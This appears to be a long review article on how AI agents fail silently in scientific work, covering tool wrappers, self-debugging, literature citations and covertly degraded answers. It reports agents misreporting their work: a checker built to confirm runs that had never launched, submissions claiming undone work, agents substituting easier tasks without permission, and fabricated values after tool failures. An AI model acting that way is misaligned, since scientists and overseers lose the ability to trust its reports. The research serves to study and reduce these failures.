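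*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied a personal-assistant agent that had 4,286 automated tests. Its silent failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and the longest-lasting ones occurred between components, where no test ran.

### The ToolUniverse audit

ToolUniverse is a platform that connects agents to scientific databases and software. Singh and colleagues randomly selected 63 of its resources and had an AI agent compare each one's website, documentation, API and wrappers to find places where information might be lost. For each suspected problem, they prepared queries that would trigger it and gave them to another agent. The queries didn't ask the agent to check whether its output was complete, because a scientist making an ordinary request wouldn't. If the first query exposed a failure, they used four more to test whether it would recur.

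Two of the authors then checked the results for 15 of the resources by repeating the tests by hand. They confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. Of these, 52 came from the API, 25 from the wrapper, and 11 from either the underlying resource or the agent's reading of the output. They couldn't identify the source of the other three.

Every test case began as a suspected failure, so ordinary requests would probably fail less often than the 46% reported here. The split between layers has a similar weakness. Comparing documents with code is good for finding gaps in an API but poor for predicting how an agent will misread a result, so the audit may undercount the agents' own mistakes.

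Missing data or fields were the most common type of failure in the audit. For example, the API of BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, reports how complete and how contaminated each genome is, but the wrapper leaves those fields out. An agent that picks a genome through the wrapper therefore can't tell a clean one from a contaminated one. Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity, returned values without units.

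Some of the mistakes were the agent's own. ChIP-Atlas, which collects data on where proteins bind to DNA, scores each binding site with this formula:

score = −10 × log₁₀(q)

Here q is the expected share of false positives among sites that score at least as high. A score of 20 means a q of 1 in 100, and a score of 40 means 1 in 10,000. The agent read a score of 500 as a raw count. A better model might have avoided this mistake, because the documentation gives the formula. But even a better model can't recover a field that the wrapper never passed on, although it might notice that the field is missing.

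The agent usually told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that a result might be truncated.

### Code that runs and is wrong

An agent with complete data can still analyse it wrongly. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent called DS-STAR scored zero on one of three benchmarks. In 405 of them (70%), the agent delivered a normal-looking result and reported no failure, so a scientist would have seen what looked like a success. Because the 70% is a share of failed runs, it doesn't measure how often DS-STAR fails.

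In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, a system of cooperating agents, on 14 astrophysics calculations with a standard cosmology program. It scored 0.85 out of 1 on average with the program's documentation and 0.15 without it. Without the documentation, about 47% of runs produced a valid output file with the wrong numbers. Even with the documentation, CMBAgent left out a setting in most runs of one task and gave a curve that was wrong by a factor of about 100,000. These calculations used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

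Rawat and Flek also gave CMBAgent four research problems, and one of them shows how a good-looking answer can contain no information. The agent had to use supernovae to estimate two quantities: the share of dark energy in the universe and the universe's present rate of expansion, H₀. The apparent brightness of a supernova, in the units astronomers use, is

m = M − 5 log₁₀(H₀) + (a term that depends on redshift and dark energy)

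where M is the supernova's true brightness. A change in H₀ can be cancelled exactly by a change in M. Unless the astronomer knows M from some other source, the data can't determine H₀, however many supernovae there are.

In all four completed runs, the agent's estimate of dark energy was very close to the published value. For H₀, it initially assumed that every value between 50 and 90 was equally likely, then reported essentially that assumption as a measurement. The average of that range is 70, between the two best-known measurements of about 67 and 73, so an astronomer could easily mistake it for a sound result. The agent's mistake was to report the number without warning that the data couldn't support it. Rawat and Flek fault the agent for adding H₀ to the analysis, but their own prompt asked for it.

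On another problem, the agent's estimates of a galaxy's dark matter mass differed by a factor of up to 800 across five runs of the same request. It never warned that an estimate was unreliable. Rawat and Flek gave the agent a failing mark for transparency on all four problems, although they had at most five runs of each and graded it themselves. A scientist who ran the galaxy analysis several times would at least have seen that the estimates disagreed.

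### Self-debugging

When an agent's code crashes, the harness usually sends the error message back to the model, which rewrites the code and tries again. This is called self-debugging, and it is standard in coding agents. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, Zhou, Qian and Leung measured its effect on silent failures in hydrology.

They gave six models seven tasks on river flow and land-surface water, with four runs of each task. In one condition, the models wrote their own Python code. In the other, they could only choose and connect tools that experts had already validated. Each run that crashed then got up to three rounds of self-debugging. The table shows the outcomes of the 168 runs in each condition:

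| | Correct | Silent failure | Obviously wrong | Crash or missing output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own code, first attempt | 9 | 27 | 21 | 111 |
| Own code, after self-debugging | 15 | 66 | 37 | 50 |
| Validated tools, first attempt | 137 | 8 | 0 | 23 |
| Validated tools, after self-debugging | 143 | 8 | 3 | 14 |

When the models wrote their own code, self-debugging raised the share of silent failures from 16% to 39%. Of the 61 crashed runs it got to finish, only 6 were correct and 39 became silent failures.

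A computer produces an error message when it can't carry out an instruction, but not when it successfully carries out the wrong one. A model that debugs its own code keeps rewriting it until the error message goes away, and nothing in that process tests whether the answer is right.

Suppose the biologist has one table of gene activity and another that lists which mice got the drug. The agent's script crashes because half the mice are labelled differently in the two tables, such as "M07" in one and "m7" in the other. The agent fixes the crash by keeping only the mice whose labels match. The script then runs and produces a clean figure based on half the animals. In other cases, the script already contained a mistake after the line that crashed, and the repair allowed that code to run.

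A crash is useful information to a scientist, and self-debugging removes it. If she discards the crashes and the obviously wrong results, 36 normal-looking results remain from the first attempt, and 25% of them are correct. After self-debugging, 81 remain, and 19% are correct. With validated tools, about 95% of the normal-looking results are correct before and after self-debugging.

The three strongest models in the study produced 26 of the 39 new silent failures. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that greater ability makes repaired code more convincing but not more correct. A simpler explanation is that strong models are better at getting code to run, so more of their crashes become finished results, both right and wrong.

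Some of these silent failures were small. Zhou and colleagues counted a run as correct only if its numbers matched the reference exactly, and one failure, in which GPT-5 treated coastal areas as entirely land, was within 1–2% of the reference. A few others, such as the choice of method for moving data between grids, were close to undisclosed defaults. The models are also no longer current. In *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a newer test of repairs to scientific software, Claude Opus 5 made 58 scientific errors over 119 tasks, and only two of them came from misdirected investigation or from patching the visible symptom. Of Kimi K3's 77 errors, 14 had these causes. Newer models may therefore be less prone to this kind of repair, although Claude Opus 5 still made many other errors.

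Asking a second model to check the first may not help much. In the hydrology tasks, different models often made the same mistake. For example, five of the six models averaged daily river flow over each month before looking for extremes, which flattens the extremes.

### When the report matches the log

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could redo a published study of treatment for macular degeneration, using data on 7,802 eyes. In 27 runs, the agent proposed research questions, wrote and carried out its own analysis plan, or carried out a plan the researchers had drafted.

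In one run, the agent's script crashed because it treated patients' vision as categories, although the agent had planned to use a continuous scale. The agent corrected the script and ran it again, but summarized only the second run, without mentioning the crash or the change. A correction like this may well be an improvement, but a scientist who opened the original script would find an analysis that hadn't produced the reported numbers.

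Other errors left even less trace. In seven of the nine runs where the agent wrote its own plan, the main analysis left out 184 of the 5,978 eyes it should have included, because the agent's code used a strict inequality at the boundary of an inclusion rule (for instance, "less than" instead of "less than or equal to"). Repeating an analysis exposes only errors that vary between runs, as in the galaxy example, so the agreement between these runs would have reassured a scientist who repeated the analysis to check it.

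The researchers' more detailed plan fixed the boundary in seven of the eight runs that finished. It also told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model and explained why, but the agent often included it anyway. In some runs this lowered the main estimate by up to 15%.

A wrong result can also look better than the right one. In one run, the agent split each patient's follow-up into too many intervals, which produced 83,088 rows of data instead of 35,949. This raised the model's concordance from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance measures how well a model ranks patients by how soon they reach an outcome, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the same run, the agent also got the direction of another effect backwards, and its summary called that finding paradoxical and offered an explanation for it.

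In nearly all the runs, the numbers in the agent's text matched its logs. A reviewer agent that compares claims with the record of what ran, like the one in Claude Science, would therefore have found little to flag. The scientist had to check the code, especially the inclusion rules, the variables in the statistical model and the number of rows at each step. The study covers one AI model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned, so its error rates may not carry over to other work. Messier data would give an agent more chances to make mistakes.

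### Agents that check their own work

On longer projects, agents also decide whether they have finished. *Into the Unknown*, the October 2026 benchmark of open research problems, includes a manual audit of 64 submissions. In 58, the agent accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 21, the agent replaced required work without permission, substituting fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal.

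A check that all experiments have run can miss ones that were planned but never launched. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the script it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, using the list of experiments in the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never run. The agent relied on the same program in its later reviews.

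In 34 of the audited submissions, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and recorded the shortfall instead of fixing it. The benchmark rightly counts this as a research weakness, but it signals the agent's limits much better than silence would, because the scientist learns what is missing.

Silent failure was common, though. Of all 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. A single violation is enough to fail the check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have helped its score.

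### Validated tools

The hydrology study gives the clearest measurement of a remedy, a system called ESFlow with a library of 24 validated tools. The model writes a short list of steps that names the tools and connects them, and a separate program checks the list before running it. The tools, which an expert has tested, handle unit conversions, averages and area weights. Silent failures made up 5% of runs with ESFlow, compared with 16% when the models wrote their own code and 39% when they also debugged it.

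Self-debugging is much safer in this setting. A crash usually means the model connected the tools wrongly or gave one a bad input, and error messages describe such mistakes well. All eight silent failures came from one small model, o4-mini, which gave the tools valid but incorrect inputs. In all four runs of one task, it read "1985–1989" as the two years 1985 and 1989.

The comparison probably makes ESFlow look better than it is. The correct answers came from workflows that the researchers built by hand, most likely with the same tools, so a model that chose the right tools would match them exactly. The library also covers only analyses that somebody has built tools for. If a new version of a climate model changes how it stores its output, an old tool may keep running but give wrong results.

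Ready-made tools still need to be validated. Wrappers are ready-made tools, and they caused 25 of the failures in the ToolUniverse audit.

The same approach can protect the numbers in a written report. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which fixed programs compute the statistics and put every reportable number on a fact sheet. The language model has to copy its numbers from the sheet, and another program checks the draft against the sheet. The system also removes some tables of weak results, such as those from models that predict barely better than chance. This prevents overclaiming, but the report needs a note in place of each removed table, or the scientist won't know that the analysis found nothing.

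### Completeness fields

A tool can also state how much of the data it has returned. In the liver gene example, the reply could include three extra fields: 1,000 records returned, 10,000 records found, result incomplete. Singh and colleagues recommend that tools disclose their limits in a form that software can read, and that wrappers and agents pass these disclosures on to the final output.

Experiments on related signals suggest that agents would make some use of such fields. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested what agents do when a tool fails to return a value. Depending on the prompt, they made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply included a notice of the failure. Agents that received a clear notice reported the failure honestly. When the prompt included one extra sentence naming a failure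 state, dishonest answers fell roughly tenfold.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found a much weaker effect. A consistency check attached a warning to suspect results, but agents still reported the flagged number in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut the rate of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, although the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. The prompt had no effect without the warning.

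The two results may differ because the tool returned no value in the first experiment, so the agent had to invent one. In the second, the tool returned a plausible number that the agent only had to repeat. A truncated list of 1,000 records is more like the second case, so a completeness field alone may not be enough.

The harness can enforce the warning instead of leaving the decision to the model. In a test where a quarter of the tool results were faulty, SilentGuard, a system that does this, answered 67% of the tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without a guard, the error rate was 24.6%. SilentGuard left a third of the tasks unanswered, but even a perfect guard would have had to withhold many answers because of the faulty results.

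Harnesses can also lose less information when they shorten long results. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, a truncation rule that accounted for rows, rather than cutting at a fixed number of characters, kept every field at every size tested.

### Checks before the analysis runs

The remaining remedy is to have the agent look for problems in the data before it starts. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman) gives the example of a file that puts all the companies in the S&P 500 stock index for each date in a single cell. An agent that expects one company per cell might extract only the first and produce a normal-looking table that follows one company instead of 500.

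A benchmark of data-preparation tasks with hidden problems measured how often an agent's answer mentioned them. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 74% of the problems when it worked in the usual way. The rate rose to 90% when the harness had the model first write a plan covering its goals, the input files and the points its answer should address, then verify the answer and retry if necessary. The same model could therefore detect many of the problems it had left out when working in the usual way.

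The average task score also rose, from 0.71 to 0.90. Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 57% of that gain to the planning step and 48% to more tolerant handling of badly formatted answers. The retry after verification added only 6%, and lower scores on some tasks offset about 10%. This fits the hydrology results, where later repairs did little for accuracy.

Two weaker models gained nothing from the method: one stopped after a couple of steps, and the other ran out of room for its accumulated tool output. A keyword search determined whether an answer mentioned a problem, so it could have missed some warnings or credited irrelevant ones. An agent can also mention a problem without solving it. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) found that agents analysing genetic data often noticed a warning sign and then carried on with the wrong method.

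## Silent gaps and errors in literature work

The biologist also asked whether anyone has linked her genes to liver scarring. An assistant that answers from the literature can fail her in four ways, and some are much harder to notice than others:

| Failure | Example | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | The answer cites a paper that doesn't exist | Look up the title |
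| Unsupported citation | The paper exists but doesn't make the claim | Read the relevant passage |
| Overgeneralised summary | A result from 12 male mice becomes "the drug reduces scarring" | Compare the wording with the study's methods and results |
| Missed study | A relevant paper never appears | Search again in a different way |

### Invented references

A language model can combine a plausible title, real researchers' names and a real journal into a reference to a paper that does not exist. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues looked for such references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers in a study published in *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that they found at least one such reference in 1 in 2,828 papers from 2023, 1 in 458 from 2025, and 1 in 277 from the first seven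 weeks of 2026.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, got much higher figures from 111 million references. They counted the titles they couldn't find in any database, took the rate before ChatGPT as ordinary error, and treated the rise since then as invention by AI. They estimated that by August 2025, AI had invented 0.27% of references in journal papers on PubMed Central, 0.21% on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on the social science server SSRN. The share of papers with at least one untraceable reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. Even the smallest rise is about nine times the share that Topaz's group found for 2025.

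The true rate probably lies between the two estimates. According to Practical Neurology, the *Lancet* audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented paper may well lack one. The audit also estimated how many of its detections were correct, but not how many invented references it missed. Zhao and colleagues may have overestimated the rate, because anything else that made recent titles harder to find, such as delays in indexing new papers, would raise their estimate. Neither audit can prove that AI produced a particular reference.

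Moderators and reviewers stop few invented references. The rate of invented references was 2.2% in submissions that arXiv rejected, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references still got past moderation. When they followed bioRxiv preprints into journals, 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Chatbots can invent references even when scientists haven't asked for any, so scientists may not expect the problem. Topaz told 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026) that he once used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked all the citations, but a journal editor still found an invented one that the chatbot had added. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary that *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. Its authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references, and most of the resulting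 references didn't exist. A tool could guard against both mistakes by comparing the reference list before and after each edit and showing the user what changed.

The newest models almost never invent references, according to a Stanford University study that Губайловский describes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. The study tested 20 models, released between mid-2024 and late 2026, for 50 weaknesses described in earlier research. Published papers will take longer to improve because some scientists use older models and because biomedical papers usually appear 100 to 200 days after submission, according to Topaz.

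Automatically looking up references can help catch invented ones, but a crude lookup raises too many false alarms. Zhao and colleagues' first search failed to match 4.9% of references, mostly because the source wasn't an academic paper or the software had misread the title. At that rate, a checker would flag 49 of every 1,000 references, although only about three in 1,000 references in journal papers are invented. Cleaning up the titles and removing non-academic sources cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. The lookup should also check more than the title. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, found a reference with a real title and the correct venue but an entirely wrong list of authors.

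Looking up a title is also becoming less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for publications that don't exist.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

A citation to a real paper passes any lookup, so the reader has to open the paper to find out whether it supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, did this automatically for reports by 14 models on 130 research questions. A program fetched each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. Four of the models show the pattern:

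| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A working link to a relevant page is a poor signal of competence because nearly every claim has one, whether or not the page supports it.

The support figures depend heavily on the scoring rules. Onweller and colleagues judged each claim against each cited page separately. If a sentence combines facts from two papers and cites both, neither page supports the whole sentence, so both citations can fail. Other tests give higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues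 used general web questions and models from early 2026 or earlier, so their percentages are a rough guide to what a biologist would see now.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. The scoring rule may also contribute, if longer searches produce more sentences that draw on several sources. Either way, asking for a more thorough search may make each citation less reliable.

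Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where such errors arise in three open-source research systems. In these systems, some agents search and take notes, and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. The researchers compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, and counted unsupported statements and lost or incomplete citations. Agents that summarised one document at a time made few errors, in as little as 0.9% of sentences in one system. In another system, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62% of sentences.

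In that second system, called AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final report came from the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that nothing in its input supported. The rest were citation mistakes, where its input contained the evidence but the report didn't cite it properly. In either case, a reader who followed the link would have found no support for the claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found similar citation mistakes in web-searching chatbots, where a substantial share of claims rested on a different source from the one cited beside them, or on a search result that the answer never cited.

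These results are a reason to show the reader a quoted passage as well as a link. A program can confirm that the words appear in the source, and the scientist can compare them with the claim in a few seconds. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator raw excerpts instead of another agent's notes and told it to avoid uncited information, the share of claims with adequate citations rose by five percentage points. The gain is modest, and an excerpt can still mislead if the next sentence in the paper qualifies it.

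### Summaries broader than the study

Suppose a paper reports that a drug reduced liver scarring in 12 male mice over eight weeks, and an assistant cites it for the claim that the drug "reduces liver scarring". The citation is real and the passage is relevant, but the summary omits the species, sex and duration, and presents a past result as a general truth.

Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: extending a claim about the people in a study to people in general, putting a past-tense result into the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Asking for accuracy made overgeneralisation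 about twice as likely as a plain request did.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones by human experts and found an odds ratio of 4.85 for overgeneralisation. Reports of the study often describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference when overgeneralisation is common. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, less than three times the human rate.

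A broad summary can still be correct. The drug may well reduce scarring in female mice too, and many scientists use the present tense out of habit. Peters and Chin-Yee measured wording, which is only a proxy for whether a reader would draw a false conclusion. The models they tested also date from early 2025 or before. In the Stanford study that Губайловский describes, nearly half of the 50 weaknesses had practically vanished from new models after an average of 16 months, so the 2025 rates may be too high for today's models.

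Telling the model to be accurate doesn't specify what accuracy requires. It is more dependable to give each claim fixed fields for the species, sample size, duration and comparison group. The biologist would then see "12 male mice, eight weeks" beside the claim, however broadly the assistant had worded it, and an empty field would show her that information was missing.

### How drug-development researchers check

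For *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence*, Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen (2026) interviewed 13 people in Switzerland who use animal studies in research, animal welfare or regulation. The interviewees had encountered most of these failures, including invented papers, incorrect citations and inaccurate summaries. One had stopped using AI to find papers after it invented too many sources, while a pharmaceutical researcher had largely replaced manual searching with AI tools.

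Their main check was to open the original paper and see whether it said what the assistant claimed. This catches invented and unsupported citations, but it might miss a problem the pharmaceutical researcher raised. An assistant could consistently present animal results as more relevant to humans than the studies justify. Each statement might look acceptable beside its source, and only someone who knew the field would notice the slant.

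The interviewees also tried a database dashboard that linked animal studies to clinical trials. One said they would compare two to four entries with the original papers and trust the tool if they matched. Such a small sample provides little assurance. If 20% of the entries were wrong, four randomly chosen ones would all be correct 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The researcher would need to check 14 to bring that chance below 5%.

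Checking even a large sample of entries wouldn't reveal what the tool had left out. The same interviewee said of its ability to find studies, "that is the only point that is hard to know and hard to verify". Others dealt with this by comparing several tools or repeating the search in PubMed.

### Studies the search never found

The assistant can check a citation or a summary against a document it has, but if it never found a study, it has nothing to check. It can count the relevant papers it found, but to calculate what share of the relevant literature they make up, it would also need the total number that exist.

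Evaluators can measure how much an assistant misses by comparing its results with a completed systematic review, for which researchers search several databases with long, carefully tested queries and screen every result. They give the assistant the review's question and calculate its recall, the share of the review's included studies that it finds. Oscar Lau and Su Golder (2025) did this with Elicit, an AI tool for literature searching, and four completed reviews. Elicit found about 40% of the included studies on average, compared with about 95% for the reviews' own searches, though it also found some included studies that those searches had missed.

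About 42% of Elicit's results were relevant, compared with 8% for the original searches. A scientist using Elicit would therefore have seen a short list with many useful papers and had little reason to suspect that more than half of the relevant literature was missing. The 40% recall is weak evidence about current tools, because it comes from only four reviews and AI search has improved since. The contrast between relevance and recall matters more, because users can judge whether the results are relevant but can't see how many relevant papers the search missed.

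Incomplete literature searches, like truncated database results, do the most harm to claims of absence. If exactly one paper links the biologist's gene to liver scarring, a search with 40% recall has a 60% chance of missing it.

A search log helps her judge such a claim. It should list the databases, the exact queries, the date, any filters, and how many papers the assistant found, how many it read in full, and how many it couldn't open. She might see from the log that every query used the word "scarring" and none used "fibrosis", the term in most of the relevant papers. Vasu and colleagues' interviewees asked for much of this, including the databases, date range and latest update. The assistant still won't be able to access some of the literature, and Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, ask what "new" can mean for an agent's discovery in that case.

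### Estimating what a search missed

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates the share of the lake's fish that they caught the first time. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for papers.

Suppose the assistant runs two different searches and screens the results for relevance. One search finds 80 relevant papers and the other finds 60, with 48 in common. The second search therefore found 48 of the first one's 80 papers, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all relevant papers, its 60 papers are 60% of the total, which must be 100. In general:

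N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of papers each search found, m is the number found by both, and N is the estimated total. Together the searches found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different papers, so about eight were missed by both. The estimate is uncertain because the overlap depends partly on chance. A standard formula gives a 95% range of about 92 to 108 papers in total, or 0 to 16 missed.

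The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a paper found by one search is as likely as any other paper to be found by the second. Real searches usually break this assumption, because well-cited papers with clear titles are easy to find by any method. Suppose another 40 relevant papers are in Chinese-language journals that neither search covers. The two searches still find 80 and 60 papers, with 48 in common, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 140 and the searches have missed 48 of them.

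The estimate is too low when both searches favour the same papers, because they overlap too much, and too high when they cover different parts of the literature and overlap too little. If one search covered mostly animal studies and the other mostly human trials, they might share only a few papers, making the missing literature look huge. Irrelevant papers that slip through screening also inflate the estimate, because the two searches are unlikely to include the same ones.

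Two queries written by the same model are probably far from independent, because the model will tend to choose similar words. A better pair would be a keyword search and a search that starts from a few known papers and follows their citations. The assistant could then report that it found 92 relevant papers, that it estimates from the two searches that it missed about eight, and that the number missed is probably higher because both searches favour well-known work. This is more useful to the biologist than "I don't know", because she can decide whether eight or more missing papers would matter.

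### When the literature itself is biased

An assistant could find and correctly summarise every published paper and still give the biologist a false picture, because researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't. This is called publication bias. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study of social science experiments by Franco and colleagues, in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones.

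Suppose 100 laboratories test a drug, and 50 find an effect and 50 don't. If 60% of the positive studies and 20% of the null ones are published, the literature contains 30 positive studies and 10 null ones. An assistant that reports "three-quarters of studies found an effect" describes the literature accurately, although only half of all the studies did.

Chauhan defines a measure of this distortion, the null result gap:

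Δ = (share of published hypotheses presented as successful) − (share that are true or replicate)

For psychology, Chauhan takes the first share as about 92% and the second as 36%, the replication rate in a well-known project that repeated 100 studies. The resulting gap of 56 percentage points is a rough figure, because a failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, and 100 studies can't represent a whole field.

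The theory of ego depletion shows how the gap could affect an assistant's answer. It holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so resisting one temptation makes it harder to resist the next. Many early experiments supported it, but in 2016 a large preregistered replication across many laboratories found little support. Chauhan imagines someone asking an AI system to propose ways of improving self-control. If its search returns mostly the early experiments and the reviews that build on them, the system can write a coherent, well-cited proposal based on ego depletion, and an automated reviewer may approve it. The error comes from the evidence the search left out, since every citation is real and supports its claim.

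Chauhan argues that biases in searching, writing and automated review multiply, and estimates that together they amplify the problem by a factor of 2.18. This is the product of three assumed values (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), not a measurement of any system. The ego-depletion example is also easier than most cases, because a better search would find the replication, which is published and well known. No search can find a null result that was never published, and one of Vasu and colleagues' interviewees said of negative results that "they're just not present".

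The assistant can still warn the biologist that some studies may be missing. It could report how many of the studies it found had null results, and search separately for failed replications. For clinical research, it could compare published trials with public registries, where researchers record a trial before its results are known. If the registry lists 12 completed trials of a drug and only five have published results, the biologist knows that seven are missing, though not what they found.

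### Retracted papers

A retracted paper usually stays online with a notice attached. An assistant may have learned from the paper before the retraction, or read a copy without the notice. Two tests that Chauhan cites suggest that older models handled this badly. Thelwall and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o-mini write 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that were retracted or had raised similar concerns, and none mentioned the problem. Yao and colleagues (2025) found that three chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok) had relied on 84 of 93 retracted articles about stem cells when answering. Current assistants that search the web have a better chance of seeing a notice, but neither test shows how often they pass it on.

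This failure is among the easiest to fix, because a program can check each reference against the Retraction Watch database when the assistant writes its answer. Chauhan proposes scoring assistants on it:

R = 1 − (retracted papers used as support without a warning ÷ all citations used as support)

An answer with 50 supporting citations, one of them retracted and unmarked, scores 0.98. Chauhan expects a system that cites broadly to score about 0.998 because retractions are rare, and recommends testing on disputed topics instead. The score also weights all citations equally, so an answer can score 0.98 and still be worthless if the retracted paper is the only direct evidence that the biologist's gene causes scarring. A retraction flag should therefore appear beside the claim that depends on the paper, as well as in the reference list.

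The absence of a flag is only weak reassurance, because journals correct the record slowly. Topaz told 林 that when his group ran its audit, 98.4% of the papers with invented references had been neither corrected nor retracted. Papers whose findings fail to replicate usually aren't retracted either, so a retraction check would have done little to correct the proposal based on ego depletion.

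## Deliberate weakening of answers, disclosed and undisclosed

Nobody intends an assistant to truncate a search or miss a study. But providers sometimes make a model's answers worse on purpose, usually to keep dangerous or commercially valuable help away from certain users. Such a limit can also affect a scientist whose work is harmless, and the damage depends largely on whether she finds out. She may meet any of four situations:

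| Situation | What she sees | What she can infer | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer, sometimes with a reason | The tool won't help with this request | Try another tool or apply for wider access |
| Visible fallback | An answer from a less capable model, with a notice | A better answer may exist | Check this one more carefully or ask elsewhere |
| Undisclosed degradation | An answer that looks normal | Nothing, so she may take a weakened answer for the model's best | Nothing, unless she already suspects a problem |
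| Unannounced change to the model | Answers that look normal but differ from last month's | Nothing from any single answer | Compare new answers with old ones, if she kept them |

Undisclosed degradation means that a provider weakens answers without telling the user when it happens. If the provider publishes its policy but marks none of the affected answers, the policy is no more useful than a general disclaimer.

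Weakened answers are also harder to catch than random mistakes, because repeating the request will probably trigger the same safeguard. They can lead to false scientific conclusions. If a researcher asks an agent to try out a new way of training models, and a hidden safeguard makes the agent do the job badly, she may conclude from the disappointing results that the method doesn't work.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

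Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A small group of vetted partners got the same model with some safeguards removed, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt at distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic said that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, but that Opus 4.8 would answer most requests about biology and chemistry.

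The system card, a 319-page report on the model's abilities and risks, also described a limit on help with developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the software that trains a model across many computers. Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and no other model would answer instead. Anthropic would alter the prompt or adjust the model itself to make the answers less useful. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

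A safeguard that affects 0.03% of traffic on average can still have a large effect on a few users. Suppose 100,000 organisations each send 1,000 requests, and the safeguard weakens the answers to 0.03% of them, or 30,000 requests. If all 30,000 come from the same 100 organisations, the safeguard weakens 30% of the answers those organisations get. The real share was probably lower, because organisations that develop AI tend to send more requests than others. If those 100 organisations each send ten times as many requests, the share falls to about 3%.

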